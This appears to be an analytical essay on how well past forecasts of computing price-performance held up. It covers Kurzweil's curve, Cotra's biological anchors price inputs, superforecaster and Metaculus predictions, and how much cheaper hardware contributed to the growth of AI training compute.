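A forum post, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), defends Kurzweil's curve and adds AMD's RX 7600 gaming card to his chart. The card does 21.4 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and cost $270, or about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s per $1,000, which the post describes as essentially on-trend. It argues that published doubling times of two to three years cover only the "GPU paradigm". In its account, each technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off, so a forecast based on the last part of one S-curve misses the start of the next. The post's fit to the chart has a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023. Extending that fit to 2030 gives a gain of about 1,000-fold, whereas an ordinary exponential trend gives about tenfold.

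The RX 7600 is only loosely on the trend. Kurzweil forecast 10^16 calculations per second for 2023, about 125 times what the card delivers for the same money. His curve climbs 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so an error of two powers of ten is easy to overlook because it takes up only a tenth of the chart's height. Such a chart is good evidence that computing has got cheaper for over a century, but it can't show whether price-performance doubled every year or every two years over the latest decade.

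Commenters raised several objections. A former chip designer used Wikipedia's list of record low prices to measure how long each hundredfold gain in speed per dollar took. The first took six years (1997 to 2003), the next nine, and the latest, ending with the RX 7600, eleven. These correspond to doubling times of 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. AI Impacts considered this list dubious, but it shows doubling times getting longer, whereas a double-exponential curve requires them to get shorter.

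Another commenter saw no theoretical reason for a double exponential and pointed to physical limits, since transistors can't be smaller than atoms and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The post's author replied that prices can fall even if chips stop getting faster, because factories become more efficient. That is possible, but there is little room for it based on the H100's production cost. Even if sold at cost, the H100 would do only about 2.6 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000 in FP8, so further gains on anything like the scale of the forecast would have to come from cheaper manufacturing or better chips.

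A third dispute was about the post's table of AI chips, which labels the RTX 4090's FP32 speed as FP8 and gives H100 speeds that are doubled by assuming sparse matrices. On those figures, Google's TPU v5e (393 trillion 8-bit operations per second, at an estimated $4,730) looks better value than the RTX 4090. A commenter pointed out that the RTX 4090's tensor cores do 661 trillion such operations per second, and the card costs about a third as much as the TPU. At that speed, it does about five times as many 8-bit operations per dollar.

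Data from after the post also fit the slower trend better. Performance per dollar in AI-chip purchases doubled every 1.7 years between 2023 and 2025, nearly twice the doubling time the curve requires. A new technology could still restore the faster trend by 2030, and GPU measurements can't rule that out. But a forecast that depends on an unidentified invention is much less certain than the smooth curve suggests.

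### Starting from a CPU after 2005

A forecaster who started later would have seen slower CPU progress and made the opposite mistake. Intel's i7-960, with a peak of 102 billion FLOP/s in FP32 and an assumed price of $500, gives a 2010 starting level of 2 × 10^11 FLOP/s per $1,000. The table extends that level by 12 years at several CPU growth rates and divides the price-performance of 2022 chips by the result. The rates for 2005–2015 and 2015–2022, from Coyle and Hampton's SPEC data, weren't available in 2010. The table uses them to represent what someone watching CPUs in those years would have come to expect.

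| CPU trend extended from 2010 | Years to a tenfold gain | Projected FLOP/s per $1,000, 2022 | RTX 4090, FP32 | RTX 4090, FP8 | H100, FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 3.8 | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1/5.6 | 1.4 | 1/8.7 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, since the 1940s | 7.7 | 7.2 × 10^12 | 7 | 57 | 4.6 |
| 2005–2015 | 9.6 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 14 | 116 | 9 |
| 2015–2022 | 24 | 6.3 × 10^11 | 82 | 650 | 52 |

In FP32, the fast rate from before 2005 overestimates computing per dollar, while the slow rates underestimate computing per dollar in every column. At the 2005–2015 rate, the FP32 forecast is too low by a factor of 14. Switching from a CPU to a GPU of the same generation accounts for about a factor of four, going by Intel's own tests of matrix multiplication. The other factor of 3.6 built up over 12 years because GPUs improved faster than CPUs. Tensor cores and shorter number formats then multiply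 the gap by eight.

Moravec made this mistake himself. By 2009, as Grace quotes him, he thought cost reductions had slowed since 1990. Home computers had reached about 10,000 MIPS, and he expected closing the gap with the brain to take another 20 or 30 years, until 2029 to 2039. The RTX 4090 reached his target in 2022, at least on peak FP16 speed. The GTX 280, a 2008 card, also had an instruction rate of roughly 10,000 MIPS but already did at least 311 billion FLOP/s, so counting instructions hid the change that made his revision unnecessary.

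The slow rates were much better at forecasting CPUs. Take a large server CPU of the mid-2020s, with assumed round numbers: 128 cores at 2.5 GHz, two 512-bit fused multiply-adds per core per clock cycle, and a price of $12,000. Each core does 64 FP32 operations per cycle, so the peak is

128 × 2.5 billion × 64 ≈ 20 trillion FLOP/s

or 1.7 × 10^12 per $1,000. Extending the i7-960 at the 2005–2015 rate for five years and at the 2015–2022 rate for ten more gives the same 1.7 × 10^12 for 2025. The exact match is luck, because the inputs are rounded, but it suggests that a CPU trend can be accurate for CPUs and still be far too low for the chips developers use. The RTX 4090 offers 30 times as much FP32 speed per dollar as this CPU. An H100 offers only about 1.3 times as much, and its real advantage is in low precision on its tensor cores. CPUs with matrix units would recover some of that ground.

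### Where the pattern breaks

Sandberg and Bostrom don't fit a simple division into fast rates before 2005 and slow ones after. Nearly all of their data came from before 2005, yet their forecast for ordinary computers was about 50 times too low for the RTX 4090 in FP32. Their series includes the slow 1970s, but their growth rate was not the main problem. Epoch AI lists it as a doubling every 2.3 years, slightly faster than the rate it measured for GPUs. (The dates they published imply a faster rate still, about 1.9 years.)

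The CPU-based forecasts started much too low. Extended back from 2042, their trend line gives between 5 × 10^9 and 4 × 10^10 FLOP/s per $1,000 in 2008, depending on which of the two growth rates one uses. The i7-960 offered 2 × 10^11 in 2010. Part of the gap exists because the i7-960 figure is the peak FP32 speed of a bare chip, while the forecasts use a whole machine's speed on a real program, usually run in FP64. The same line comes within a factor of about two of the H100 in FP32, because Nvidia charges data-centre prices for a chip that is slower than the RTX 4090 in that format.

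The fast rates also do better when lower-precision operations count. At the 2000–2005 rate, the projection from the i7-960 is 5.6 times too high for the RTX 4090 in FP32, but 1.4 times too low in FP8. Annual doubling from the 365 MIPS that $1,000 bought when Kurzweil wrote in 1999 gives 3 × 10^15 operations per second in 2022, about 7.5 times the card's FP8 speed. That is an error of less than three doublings in 23 years. The comparison favors the forecast, since an 8-bit operation does much less than a typical instruction on a 1999 processor. Kurzweil's own figures were still too high, because they assumed that the doubling time would shrink.

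Rental prices allow a test that doesn't depend on the price of a bare chip. In April 2015 Grace estimated that renting one FLOP/s for an hour cost about 10^−13 dollars, or $100,000 an hour for 10^18 FLOP/s. She expected the price to fall tenfold about every four years, the rate AI Impacts had found for the previous quarter of a century. At that rate, it would have fallen about 420-fold by October 2025, to about $240 an hour. The cheapest one-year H100 contracts then cost $1.70 an hour for 990 trillion FLOP/s in FP16, so 10^18 FLOP/s cost about $1,700 an hour, seven times the forecast. In FP8 it cost half that. The FP16 rental price per FLOP/s fell tenfold about every six years, a rate between the fast and slow CPU records.

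GPUs have fallen furthest short of the old forecasts in memory. Moravec thought a computer should have about one megabyte for each MIPS, so that it takes about a second to run once through its memory, and he put the brain's memory at 100 million megabytes, or 100 terabytes. Bostrom used the same ratio of one byte per operation per second and expected speed to be the bottleneck. A $1,000 computer has roughly reached Moravec's target for arithmetic, but the RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 4,000 times less than his figure. At its FP32 peak, it could do one operation for every byte in 0.3 milliseconds.

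## How did hardware price forecasts made since 2018 fare?

Forecasters writing since 2018 have mostly started from GPUs, so they have generally missed by less than those who extended CPU trends. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast how much computing a dollar would buy in 2025. Her figure was 1.7 times too low for a developer who rented H100s late that year. She raised it almost tenfold in 2022, which made it too high for most buyers. The superforecasters in a 2022 tournament set their starting level several times too low, partly because many used old price data, and they expected computing to get cheaper about half as fast as it has on data-centre GPUs. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected better value than buyers got.

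### Cotra's starting level and growth rate

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation the training would need by comparing it with biological processes, such as the computation a human brain does during childhood. She then forecast how much computation a developer could buy in each later year, based on hardware prices, spending and progress in algorithms.

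Hardware prices were a small part of Ajeya Cotra's work on biological anchors. She called her price forecasts "the most likely to be knowably mistaken" in the report (quoted in Hadshar 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*). She had not read the chip industry's own price forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts, and she trusted her figures only until about 2040.

Her starting point was the rental price of Nvidia's V100, about $1 an hour. She assumed that a training run would use a third of the chip's peak speed. With the 125 trillion FLOP/s of the V100's tensor cores in FP16, that gives

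125 × 10^12 × 3,600 / 3 ≈ 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

and Cotra used a round 10^17 for 2020. Her starting level therefore already included the gains from tensor cores and 16-bit numbers. Starting from the V100's FP32 speed on its ordinary units would have made it eight times lower.

She then assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years. Five years is two halvings, so her forecast for 2025 was 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. The rate was a compromise between Moore's law, which she described as a doubling every one to two years, and the record for 2008 to 2018, when FLOP per dollar had doubled only every three to four years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, a forum post that criticises the forecast, quotes her three reasons:

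- Recent data are usually more informative than old data, and the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.
- The faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change of hardware, so she did not want to extend a ten-year slowdown over several times ten years.
- A technical adviser told her that Nvidia's new A100 was a big enough improvement on the V100 to suggest a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years.

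She also expected progress to stop eventually. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts analyzing her model, FLOP per dollar levels off after a millionfold gain by 2100. That is half as many powers of ten as in the previous 60 years.

### The one-time gain from specialised chips

Cotra checked her rate by listing where the gains might come from. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises her list, which covers about 20 years.

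| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers recover research costs over more years as designs change less often | 2 |
| Lower sale prices for the same reason | 2 |
| Economies of scale, further specialisation and closer optimisation | 2 |
| Product | 144 |

A 144-fold gain in 20 years means doubling every 2.8 years, while her 2.5-year doubling time gives a 256-fold gain over the same period. The two estimates are close, given how rough the factors are.

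She expected the sixfold gain from chip design to happen once, within five to ten years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers would double the speed, and a better balance between arithmetic and communication would cut costs about threefold. She had estimated that moving data accounted for 70 to 80% of a GPU's cost. Putting more memory close to the arithmetic units would reduce that share.

The factor of three looks optimistic on her own numbers. If communication is 75% of a chip's cost and falls until it costs no more than the arithmetic, the total cost falls by a factor of two. If communication starts at 80%, the factor is 2.5. A factor of three would require communication to cost less than the arithmetic.

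The 8-bit half of the prediction came true in hardware two years later with the H100, and DeepSeek used FP8 for most of its training in 2024. The communication half is harder to judge. Nvidia raised the amount of arithmetic per byte moved, as Cotra expected, but high-bandwidth memory has become a larger share of the cost of building an accelerator, so moving data still accounts for much of the cost.

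Cotra's forecast rises fourfold between 2020 and 2025 and fourfold again by 2030, with no separate step for the sixfold gain from specialisation. If specialisation provides that gain within those ten years, it accounts for 2.6 of the four doublings, leaving 1.4 for everything else, or one every seven years. Her steady 2.5-year doubling time therefore includes a one-time gain. Keeping up that rate after 2030 would require another source of improvement, and she relies on lower costs for that.

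The three factors of two on the cost side all depend on chip designs stabilizing. *Transformative AI and Compute* describes this as hardware first getting better and then getting cheaper. As of 2026, only the first stage has happened. New designs still arrive every year or two, launch prices have risen, and Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%. With that margin, prices could fall later without better technology, but a forecast for 2025 could not rely on that.

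### Checking the 2020 forecast

In October 2025 the cheapest one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour. Running at a third of its FP16 peak, the chip performed about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar at that price, 1.75 times Cotra's forecast. This is the fairest comparison because it uses the same kind of price, the same number format and the same utilisation as her forecast.

Most of the error came from the starting level, which she rounded from 1.5 × 10^17 down to 10^17, a factor of 1.5. The remaining factor of about 1.17 arose because prices fell faster than she expected. The price of rented FP16 computing fell by a factor of 4.7 in the five years to October 2025, compared with the factor of 4 she forecast, so it halved about every 2.25 years instead of every 2.5.

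A year later, in October 2026, her forecast was about 5.3 × 10^17, but rents had risen, and an H100 at the $2.74 an hour that customers were paying delivered only 4.3 × 10^17. Over that year her forecast went from 1.75 times too low to 1.2 times too high for the same chip. Rental prices are noisy, so an error of less than a factor of two in either direction is weak evidence about the underlying trend.

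### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra decided that her starting level had been almost ten times too low. Hadshar quotes her three reasons. The V100 was on its way out in 2020, and the A100 that replaced it did two to three times as much per dollar. Big companies paid two to three times less than the rental price she had used. Finally, utilisation had improved from about a third to perhaps a half. She multiplied the middle values and kept the growth rate:

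10^17 × 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5 ≈ 9.4 × 10^17 in 2020

9.4 × 10^17 × 4 ≈ 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025

The first correction confuses the level of price-performance with its growth. Cotra said that the V100 was a better guide to 2018 or 2019 than to 2020. Moving the estimate forward by one or two years at her own growth rate raises it by a factor of 1.3 to 1.7, but her correction raised it by a factor of 2.5, which is equivalent to 3.3 years of growth. Switching to the newest chip added several years of progress to her starting level, yet she kept the same growth rate from there. If renters in 2020 had got 2.5 times the V100's FP16 FLOP per dollar, H100 renters in October 2025 got only 1.9 times as much per dollar as the 2020 renters, which is a doubling every five and a half years.

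The discount depends on the buyer. A buyer who paid $26,000 for an H100 could not have got a 2.5-fold discount on the cheapest rental contracts. That discount would reduce the $1.70 rental price to $0.68 an hour, but the chip costs $0.74 an hour over four years, before the server, network and electricity. Google could come closer with its TPUs because it does not pay Nvidia's margin.

Utilisation improved, but by less than she thought. Meta reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 run, which justifies a factor of about 1.2 rather than 1.5.

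The table compares both of her forecasts for 2025 with what different developers got. All rows use peak FP16 speed and a four-year life for chips that a developer owns. The GB200 row uses Epoch AI's estimate that the chip offers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of an H100.

| What the developer paid for in 2025 | Utilisation | FLOP per dollar | Against the 2020 forecast | Against the 2022 revision |
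|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year rental | one-third | 0.7 × 10^18 | 1.7× | 1/5.4 |
| H100, one-year rental | one-half | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.6× | 1/3.6 |
| H100 with server, network, electricity and building | one-half | 1.4 × 10^18 | 3.4× | 1/2.8 |
| H100, chip alone | one-half | 2.4 × 10^18 | 6× | 1/1.6 |
| GB200, chip alone | one-half | 4.2 × 10^18 | 11× | 1.1× |

The revised figure is right for a company that buys the best-value Nvidia chip, keeps it busy for four years at half its peak speed, and counts only the chip's price. For anyone with ordinary costs, it is about three to five times too high. The 2020 figure is too low in every row, but it is closer than the revised figure for renters.

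The errors in both forecasts came from prices and the choice of reference chip, not from leaving out specialised circuits or low-precision numbers. Cotra counted the V100's tensor cores from the beginning and listed the step to 8 bits in advance. FP8 would make the revised forecast look better, but judging by DeepSeek's run, the improvement would be smaller than the doubling in peak speed.

### Was a 2.5-year halving too optimistic?

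*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* appeared before her revision and argues for slower progress. It cites an estimate by the Median Group, a research organisation, that prices had halved only every 3.5 years over the previous decade. It attributes the slowdown mainly to the end of Dennard scaling and finds a similar slowdown in the speeds of the world's fastest supercomputers. Its author expected prices to keep halving every three to four years or more slowly, and gave about a 20% chance that progress would become robustly faster over the next 20 years and stay so for another 30. He found the argument about the A100 particularly weak.

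One commenter replied that the relevant price was that of computing for large AI training runs, not computing in general. The commenter expected specialised chips, better networks and lower-precision number formats to make that price fall faster for perhaps ten years, though not for ever. The data since then support the commenter. FP16 speed per dollar on Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled about every two years, and the Dennard argument concerns clock speeds, on which GPUs depend much less than CPUs.

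The choice between 2.5 and 3.5 years made little difference to the 2025 forecast. Starting from Cotra's 10^17 in 2020, a 3.5-year halving time gives 2.7 × 10^17 in 2025, and her 2.5-year halving time gives 4 × 10^17. The choice matters a great deal over the 50 years for which she used the rate, because 20 doublings are a factor of about a million, while the 14.3 doublings at the slower pace are a factor of about 20,000. Five years of fast growth therefore can't refute the post's argument, particularly since part of that growth came from one-time steps.

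It also objects that Cotra used a single number for each trend. Her final range of dates for affordable transformative AI included her uncertainty about how much computation training would take, but not her uncertainty about prices. A commenter noted that including uncertainty about prices would make both early and late dates more likely.

A different commenter, who works in a related industry, raised a limit that neither side had modelled. The cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes most advanced chips, opened a $17 billion factory in 2020, when world output was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, one factory would cost the whole world's output by about 2080. A reply pointed out that factories have become more productive as they have become more expensive, so the cost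 of each chip has stayed fairly stable. That can continue only while someone can afford the next factory, because a smaller one produces chips at a higher unit cost. The limit does not affect prices up to 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust any forecast that assumes a fixed rate of improvement beyond the 2040s.

Later modellers have moved away from fixed rates of hardware progress. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* keeps the outline of Cotra's model but makes progress depend on how much companies spend on research and development. It uses a type of economic model in which each improvement takes more research than the last, so progress slows unless research keeps growing. Cotra accepted much the same point in 2022, writing that profitable AI products would probably attract more investment in chip research and speed up progress, but she kept the 2.5-year rate in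 her own model.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast risks to humanity and related trends. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a strong record in earlier forecasting contests, and the others were experts on one or more of the risks. They worked in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

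For Question 47, participants forecast the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of a billion FLOP/s on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They had to use the retail price at the chip's release, without bulk discounts. About 30 superforecasters answered, and Hadshar converted their answers into FLOP per dollar to compare them with Cotra's inputs.

| | Cotra, 2020 | Cotra, 2022 | Superforecasters, median | Superforecasters, 90% range |
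|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 (2025) | 3.8 × 10^18 (2025) | 7 × 10^17 (2024) | 3.6 × 10^17 to 1.5 × 10^18 |
| Years for the price to halve | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4.1 | 2.6 to 7.5 |

Cotra's revised line is about 70 times higher than the superforecasters' in 2050. It is about four times higher in 2024, and its faster growth multiplies that gap by about 17 over the next 26 years.

The superforecasters gave several reasons for expecting slow progress. One team said the decline in prices had slowed since 2010, and another cited an industry roadmap that described Moore's law as faltering. Others mentioned a possible war over Taiwan, physical limits on transistors, scarce materials and the chance that designers might shift their attention from arithmetic to memory. The more optimistic forecasters pointed to optical or quantum computing, or to a return of the old tenfold gain every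 four or eight years.

Many of the forecasts also relied on bad data. In one team, five of the eight members used data that the team itself described as faulty in its summary. Many forecasters used an outdated Wikipedia article mentioned in the question's background, which even after an update left out data-centre chips such as the H100. As a result, some predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already on offer in 2022. Better figures were available in Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, which came out the same year and listed 470 GPUs.

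### How the tournament forecast turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to be settled. These include questions on AI benchmarks, hydrogen and carbon capture, but none on hardware prices. The superforecasters underestimated AI. They gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and AI systems did so that month. Individual participants also did no better than a simple program that extended the current trend.

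Retail prices allow a rough check on question 47. AMD's RX 7600, the 2023 card that *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* adds to Kurzweil's chart, cost 1.3 cents per billion FLOP/s in FP32, so a dollar bought 7.9 × 10^10 FLOP/s. To do the superforecasters' 7 × 10^17 FLOP for each dollar of its price, the card has to run at its peak speed for

7 × 10^17 / 7.9 × 10^10 ≈ 8.9 million seconds

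which is about 100 days. At a third of its peak it needs 300 days. Graphics cards last for years, so the median was too low more than a year before its deadline. Over four years at a third of peak speed, the card does about 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, nearly five times the median.

Hadshar reached the same conclusion in July 2023 by a different method, arguing that Epoch AI's estimate of the current level was already outside the superforecasters' 90% range and that Cotra's revised forecast was bound to be closer. In October 2025, a renter with an H100 at one-third utilisation did get about 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which matches the superforecasters' figure. The match is a coincidence, because rent includes electricity, buildings and the owner's profit, which the question left out.

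The forecast growth rate is harder to judge. A halving in price every 4.1 years is a tenfold fall in 13.6 years, in the middle of the 10 to 16 years in AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing*. That rate may have been about right for the cheapest retail card in FP32. The best card of 2017 cost 3 cents per billion FLOP/s and the RX 7600 cost 1.3 cents six years later, which implies a halving about every four to five years, depending on how one adjusts for inflation. Two cards are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the superforecasters were too pessimistic about the quantity they were asked to forecast.

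The superforecasters were too pessimistic about the price of training AI, which is what Cotra's model needs. Hadshar attributes most of the short-run difference in rates to Cotra's allowance for lower-precision numbers and a better balance between arithmetic and communication. The superforecasters had no reason to allow for these, because they were forecasting the price of a plain FLOP/s. So leaving out specialised circuits and lower precision did affect the growth rate in this case, because someone else used their forecasts in a model of AI training. It also affected the price level, since an RTX 4090 costs about half a cent per billion FLOP/s in FP16 and nearly two cents in FP32. The outdated prices made the error in the level larger.

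### What the slower rate did to Cotra's model

In Cotra's model, the probability that a developer could afford the computation for transformative AI by 2050 was about 46%. With the superforecasters' median inputs, the probability fell to about 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
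| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

Hadshar found that slower growth in spending was the biggest cause of the shift, and the slower fall in hardware prices was the other main cause. The rate at which prices fall can still change a forecast by many years. Suppose a training run becomes affordable once computation is 1,000 times cheaper than in 2024. That would take 25 years if prices halve every 2.5 years, and 41 years if they halve every 4.1 years. Growth in budgets and better algorithms would shorten both periods.

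The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI was much less likely than these dates imply. In a survey at the end of the tournament, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, while Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. Most of them probably rejected her estimate of the computation required, or the idea that computation was the main obstacle. Better hardware data would therefore have done little to change their minds about AI, though it would have brought the dates in the table forward.

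### The Metaculus question on graphics cards

Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)* uses a different measure of value. Forecasters predicted the G3D Mark per dollar of the best GPU available on each of several dates. G3D Mark is Passmark's score for how fast a card draws 3D graphics.

For one of the dates, the median forecast was 63.9, and the middle half of the forecast probability lay between 60.8 and 67.6. The result was 40.8, more than a third below the median. The forecasters had been very confident, giving only a 0.3% chance to values under 35, the bottom of the scale. The combined forecast scored −158.9 on Metaculus, where treating every value on the scale as equally likely scores about zero. This was slightly better than the average participant's score. Of the other dates with a result, one had a value below the bottom of the scale and another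 had a value of 80.1. For two dates without a result, the median forecasts are 213 and 236.

Card prices are a likelier cause of the miss at 40.8 than an error in the growth rate, which is an unlikely explanation because such errors build up slowly. Someone who expected the score per dollar to double every two years when it doubled every 2.5 would need about six and a half years to be 1.57 times too high. If a shortage raises prices by half, the score per dollar falls by a third, even though every card is as fast as before. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* mentions a GPU shortage at about the time of the tournament. The resolved values, one of which is nearly double another, also look more like swings in price than a steady trend in chip design.

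Specialised circuits and lower precision did not cause this miss. Leaving out their gains makes a forecast of AI hardware too pessimistic, but these forecasters were too optimistic about a 3D-graphics score, which barely reflects a card's tensor cores. That also makes the question a poor guide to training costs, which depend on the price of matrix multiplication on data-centre chips. Between 2017 and 2023, that price fell much faster than the price of drawing a frame of a video game.

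## How much of the growth in training compute came from cheaper hardware?

Cheaper hardware accounted for roughly 15 to 25% of the growth in compute for the largest AI training runs between 2012 and 2025, measured in orders of magnitude because the sources of growth multiply. The rest came from developers buying far more chips and running them for longer. Hardware was also a small part of the error in the best-known forecast, Cotra's 2020 report. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander attributes most of that error to algorithms, which improved about threefold a year when Cotra had expected 1.3-fold.

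### From AlexNet to Grok 4

AlexNet took about 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP to train in 2012. Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest known run on Epoch AI's list of key findings. That is 1.1 billion times as much in 13 years, or fivefold growth a year. Broader samples give similar rates. *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year* (Sevilla, 2024) reports four- to fivefold yearly growth from 2010 to May 2024, and *Trends in AI* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports fivefold yearly growth since 2020 for the leading language models.

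The table shows how much of the billionfold rise each hardware trend would explain. The top three rows use doubling times measured on GPUs and AI chips. The bottom two use AI Impacts' 2017 estimate of a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years.

| Hardware trend | Gain in FLOP per dollar over 13 years | Powers of ten | Share of the growth | Left for spending and longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 1.7 years | 200× | 2.3 | 25% | 5 million× |
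| Doubling every 2 years | 90× | 2.0 | 22% | 12 million× |
| Doubling every 2.5 years | 37× | 1.6 | 17% | 30 million× |
| Tenfold every 10 years | 20× | 1.3 | 14% | 54 million× |
| Tenfold every 16 years | 6.5× | 0.8 | 9% | 170 million× |

The top row probably overstates the contribution of cheaper hardware, because the 1.7-year figure comes from chip purchases in 2023 to 2025 and includes the GB300's unusual speed in FP4.

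A check on the chips themselves gives a figure below the GPU trends. AlexNet's two GTX 580 cards each averaged about 480 billion FLOP/s. Suppose each cost $500, and suppose Grok 4 ran entirely on $26,000 H100s at the 40% of peak speed that Meta reached with Llama 3. Spreading each chip's price over four years of continuous use gives these figures:

| | AlexNet | Grok 4, if trained on H100s | Ratio |
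|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s achieved per chip | 4.8 × 10^11 | 4.0 × 10^14 | 830× |
| Price per chip | $500 | $26,000 | 52× |
| FLOP per dollar | 1.2 × 10^17 | 1.9 × 10^18 | 16× |
| Chip cost of the run | $4 | $260 million | 69 million× |

After inflation, FLOP per dollar rose about 22-fold, which is 15% of the nine powers of ten of growth in training compute, measured on a log scale. The gain is low because AlexNet's creators used gaming cards, which are much better value than data-centre chips. The RTX 4090, a 2022 gaming card, would have given about 86 times as much FP16 arithmetic per dollar as the GTX 580 if it also ran at 40% of its peak. That is close to what doubling every two years would give, but the developers of the biggest models need data-centre chips, so they could not get the full gain.

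Starting from AlexNet also leaves out the one-time jump from CPUs to GPUs, since AlexNet already ran on GPUs. Each of its GPUs did the work of about five Intel i7-960 CPUs, and each of those CPUs cost about as much as the GPU. The same money spent on CPUs in 2012 would therefore have bought about a fifth of the compute, and the growth in training compute up to Grok 4 would be 9.7 powers of ten instead of nine. Based on the GPU doubling times, cheaper hardware would account for 2.3 to 3.0 of those powers of ten, or 23 to 31%.

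The choice of hardware price-performance trend makes little difference to forecast dates over this period. A forecaster in 2012 who predicted spending and run lengths correctly, but used AI Impacts' rates instead of the GPU rates, would have underestimated 2025 training compute by a factor of 1.8 to 31. With compute growing fivefold a year, a 31-fold error equals about two years of growth.

### Chips, speed and time

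Spending is hard to define because a developer can spend more by building a larger cluster or by running the same cluster for longer. Epoch AI splits training compute into the number of chips, the speed of each chip and the length of the run, without using prices. It fitted a separate trend to each, using models released since 2018 that were among the ten largest of their time.

| | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of the growth |
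|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50 to 1.91× | 41% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36 to 1.48× | 27% |
| Length of run | 1.53× | 1.37 to 1.71× | 33% |

The 27% for speed per chip is too high as a measure of cheaper hardware, because chips have also become more expensive. With the 14.8% yearly rise in launch prices that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the growth per dollar is

1.41 / 1.148 ≈ 1.23

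On that basis, cheaper hardware supplied about 16% of the growth, larger spending on clusters 51% and longer runs 33%. The split is rough because the price trend covers only Nvidia's chips, while some of the largest models were trained on Google's TPUs. If the data begin in 2017 instead of 2018, speed per chip grows 1.6-fold a year, which raises the hardware share to about 23%. Epoch also found that utilisation rose about 1.1-fold a year, but it had figures for only 22 models and left the trend out.

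Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in cost ought to give the hardware trend. Epoch AI reports that training compute grows fivefold a year and training costs grow 3.5-fold, which implies that FLOP per dollar improves 43% a year, very close to the long-run FP16 trend. This agreement is weak evidence because Epoch's interval for compute growth runs from fourfold to sixfold, which would put the improvement anywhere from 14% to 71%. John Crox ran into the same problem in 2025 when he used Epoch's data to test an AI forecast. Epoch's site then listed 4.6-fold growth in compute and 2.6-fold growth in spending, which implied that hardware improved 77% a year, while the site's own hardware figure was 35%.

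Anthropic's spending on compute has grown much faster than the performance per dollar of AI chips. It rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a November 2026 item listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At an annual rate, that is about 90 times as much. Performance per dollar in AI-chip purchases grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, and at that rate it would grow only about 3.3-fold over three years. Anthropic's compute spending also covers experiments and running models for customers, so it doesn't measure the cost of any single training run.

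Longer training runs can't keep adding to compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020 and that runs much longer than a year are unlikely under current conditions. At that rate, a typical large run that now lasts 100 days would last a year in less than four years. Compute would then grow about 3.4-fold a year instead of 4.8-fold, unless developers bought chips faster. Epoch credits longer runs with about a third of the growth since 2020, but 1.4-fold out of 4.8-fold is only about a fifth on a log scale. A third is closer to the share implied by the 1.53-fold trend since 2018.

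### Two checks on the forecasts

Cotra's model and its successor, Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model, both forecast effective compute, which is the number of FLOP in a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A run with twice the FLOP and algorithms three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. According to Alexander, this moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the work people do, from 2053 to 2043.

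Crox replaced the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch's. He found that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, from fourfold growth in FLOP and threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency. The default settings of Davidson's interactive model gave about 2.5-fold. Alexander, drawing on Crox's work and Epoch's data, compares 10.7-fold with 3.6-fold.

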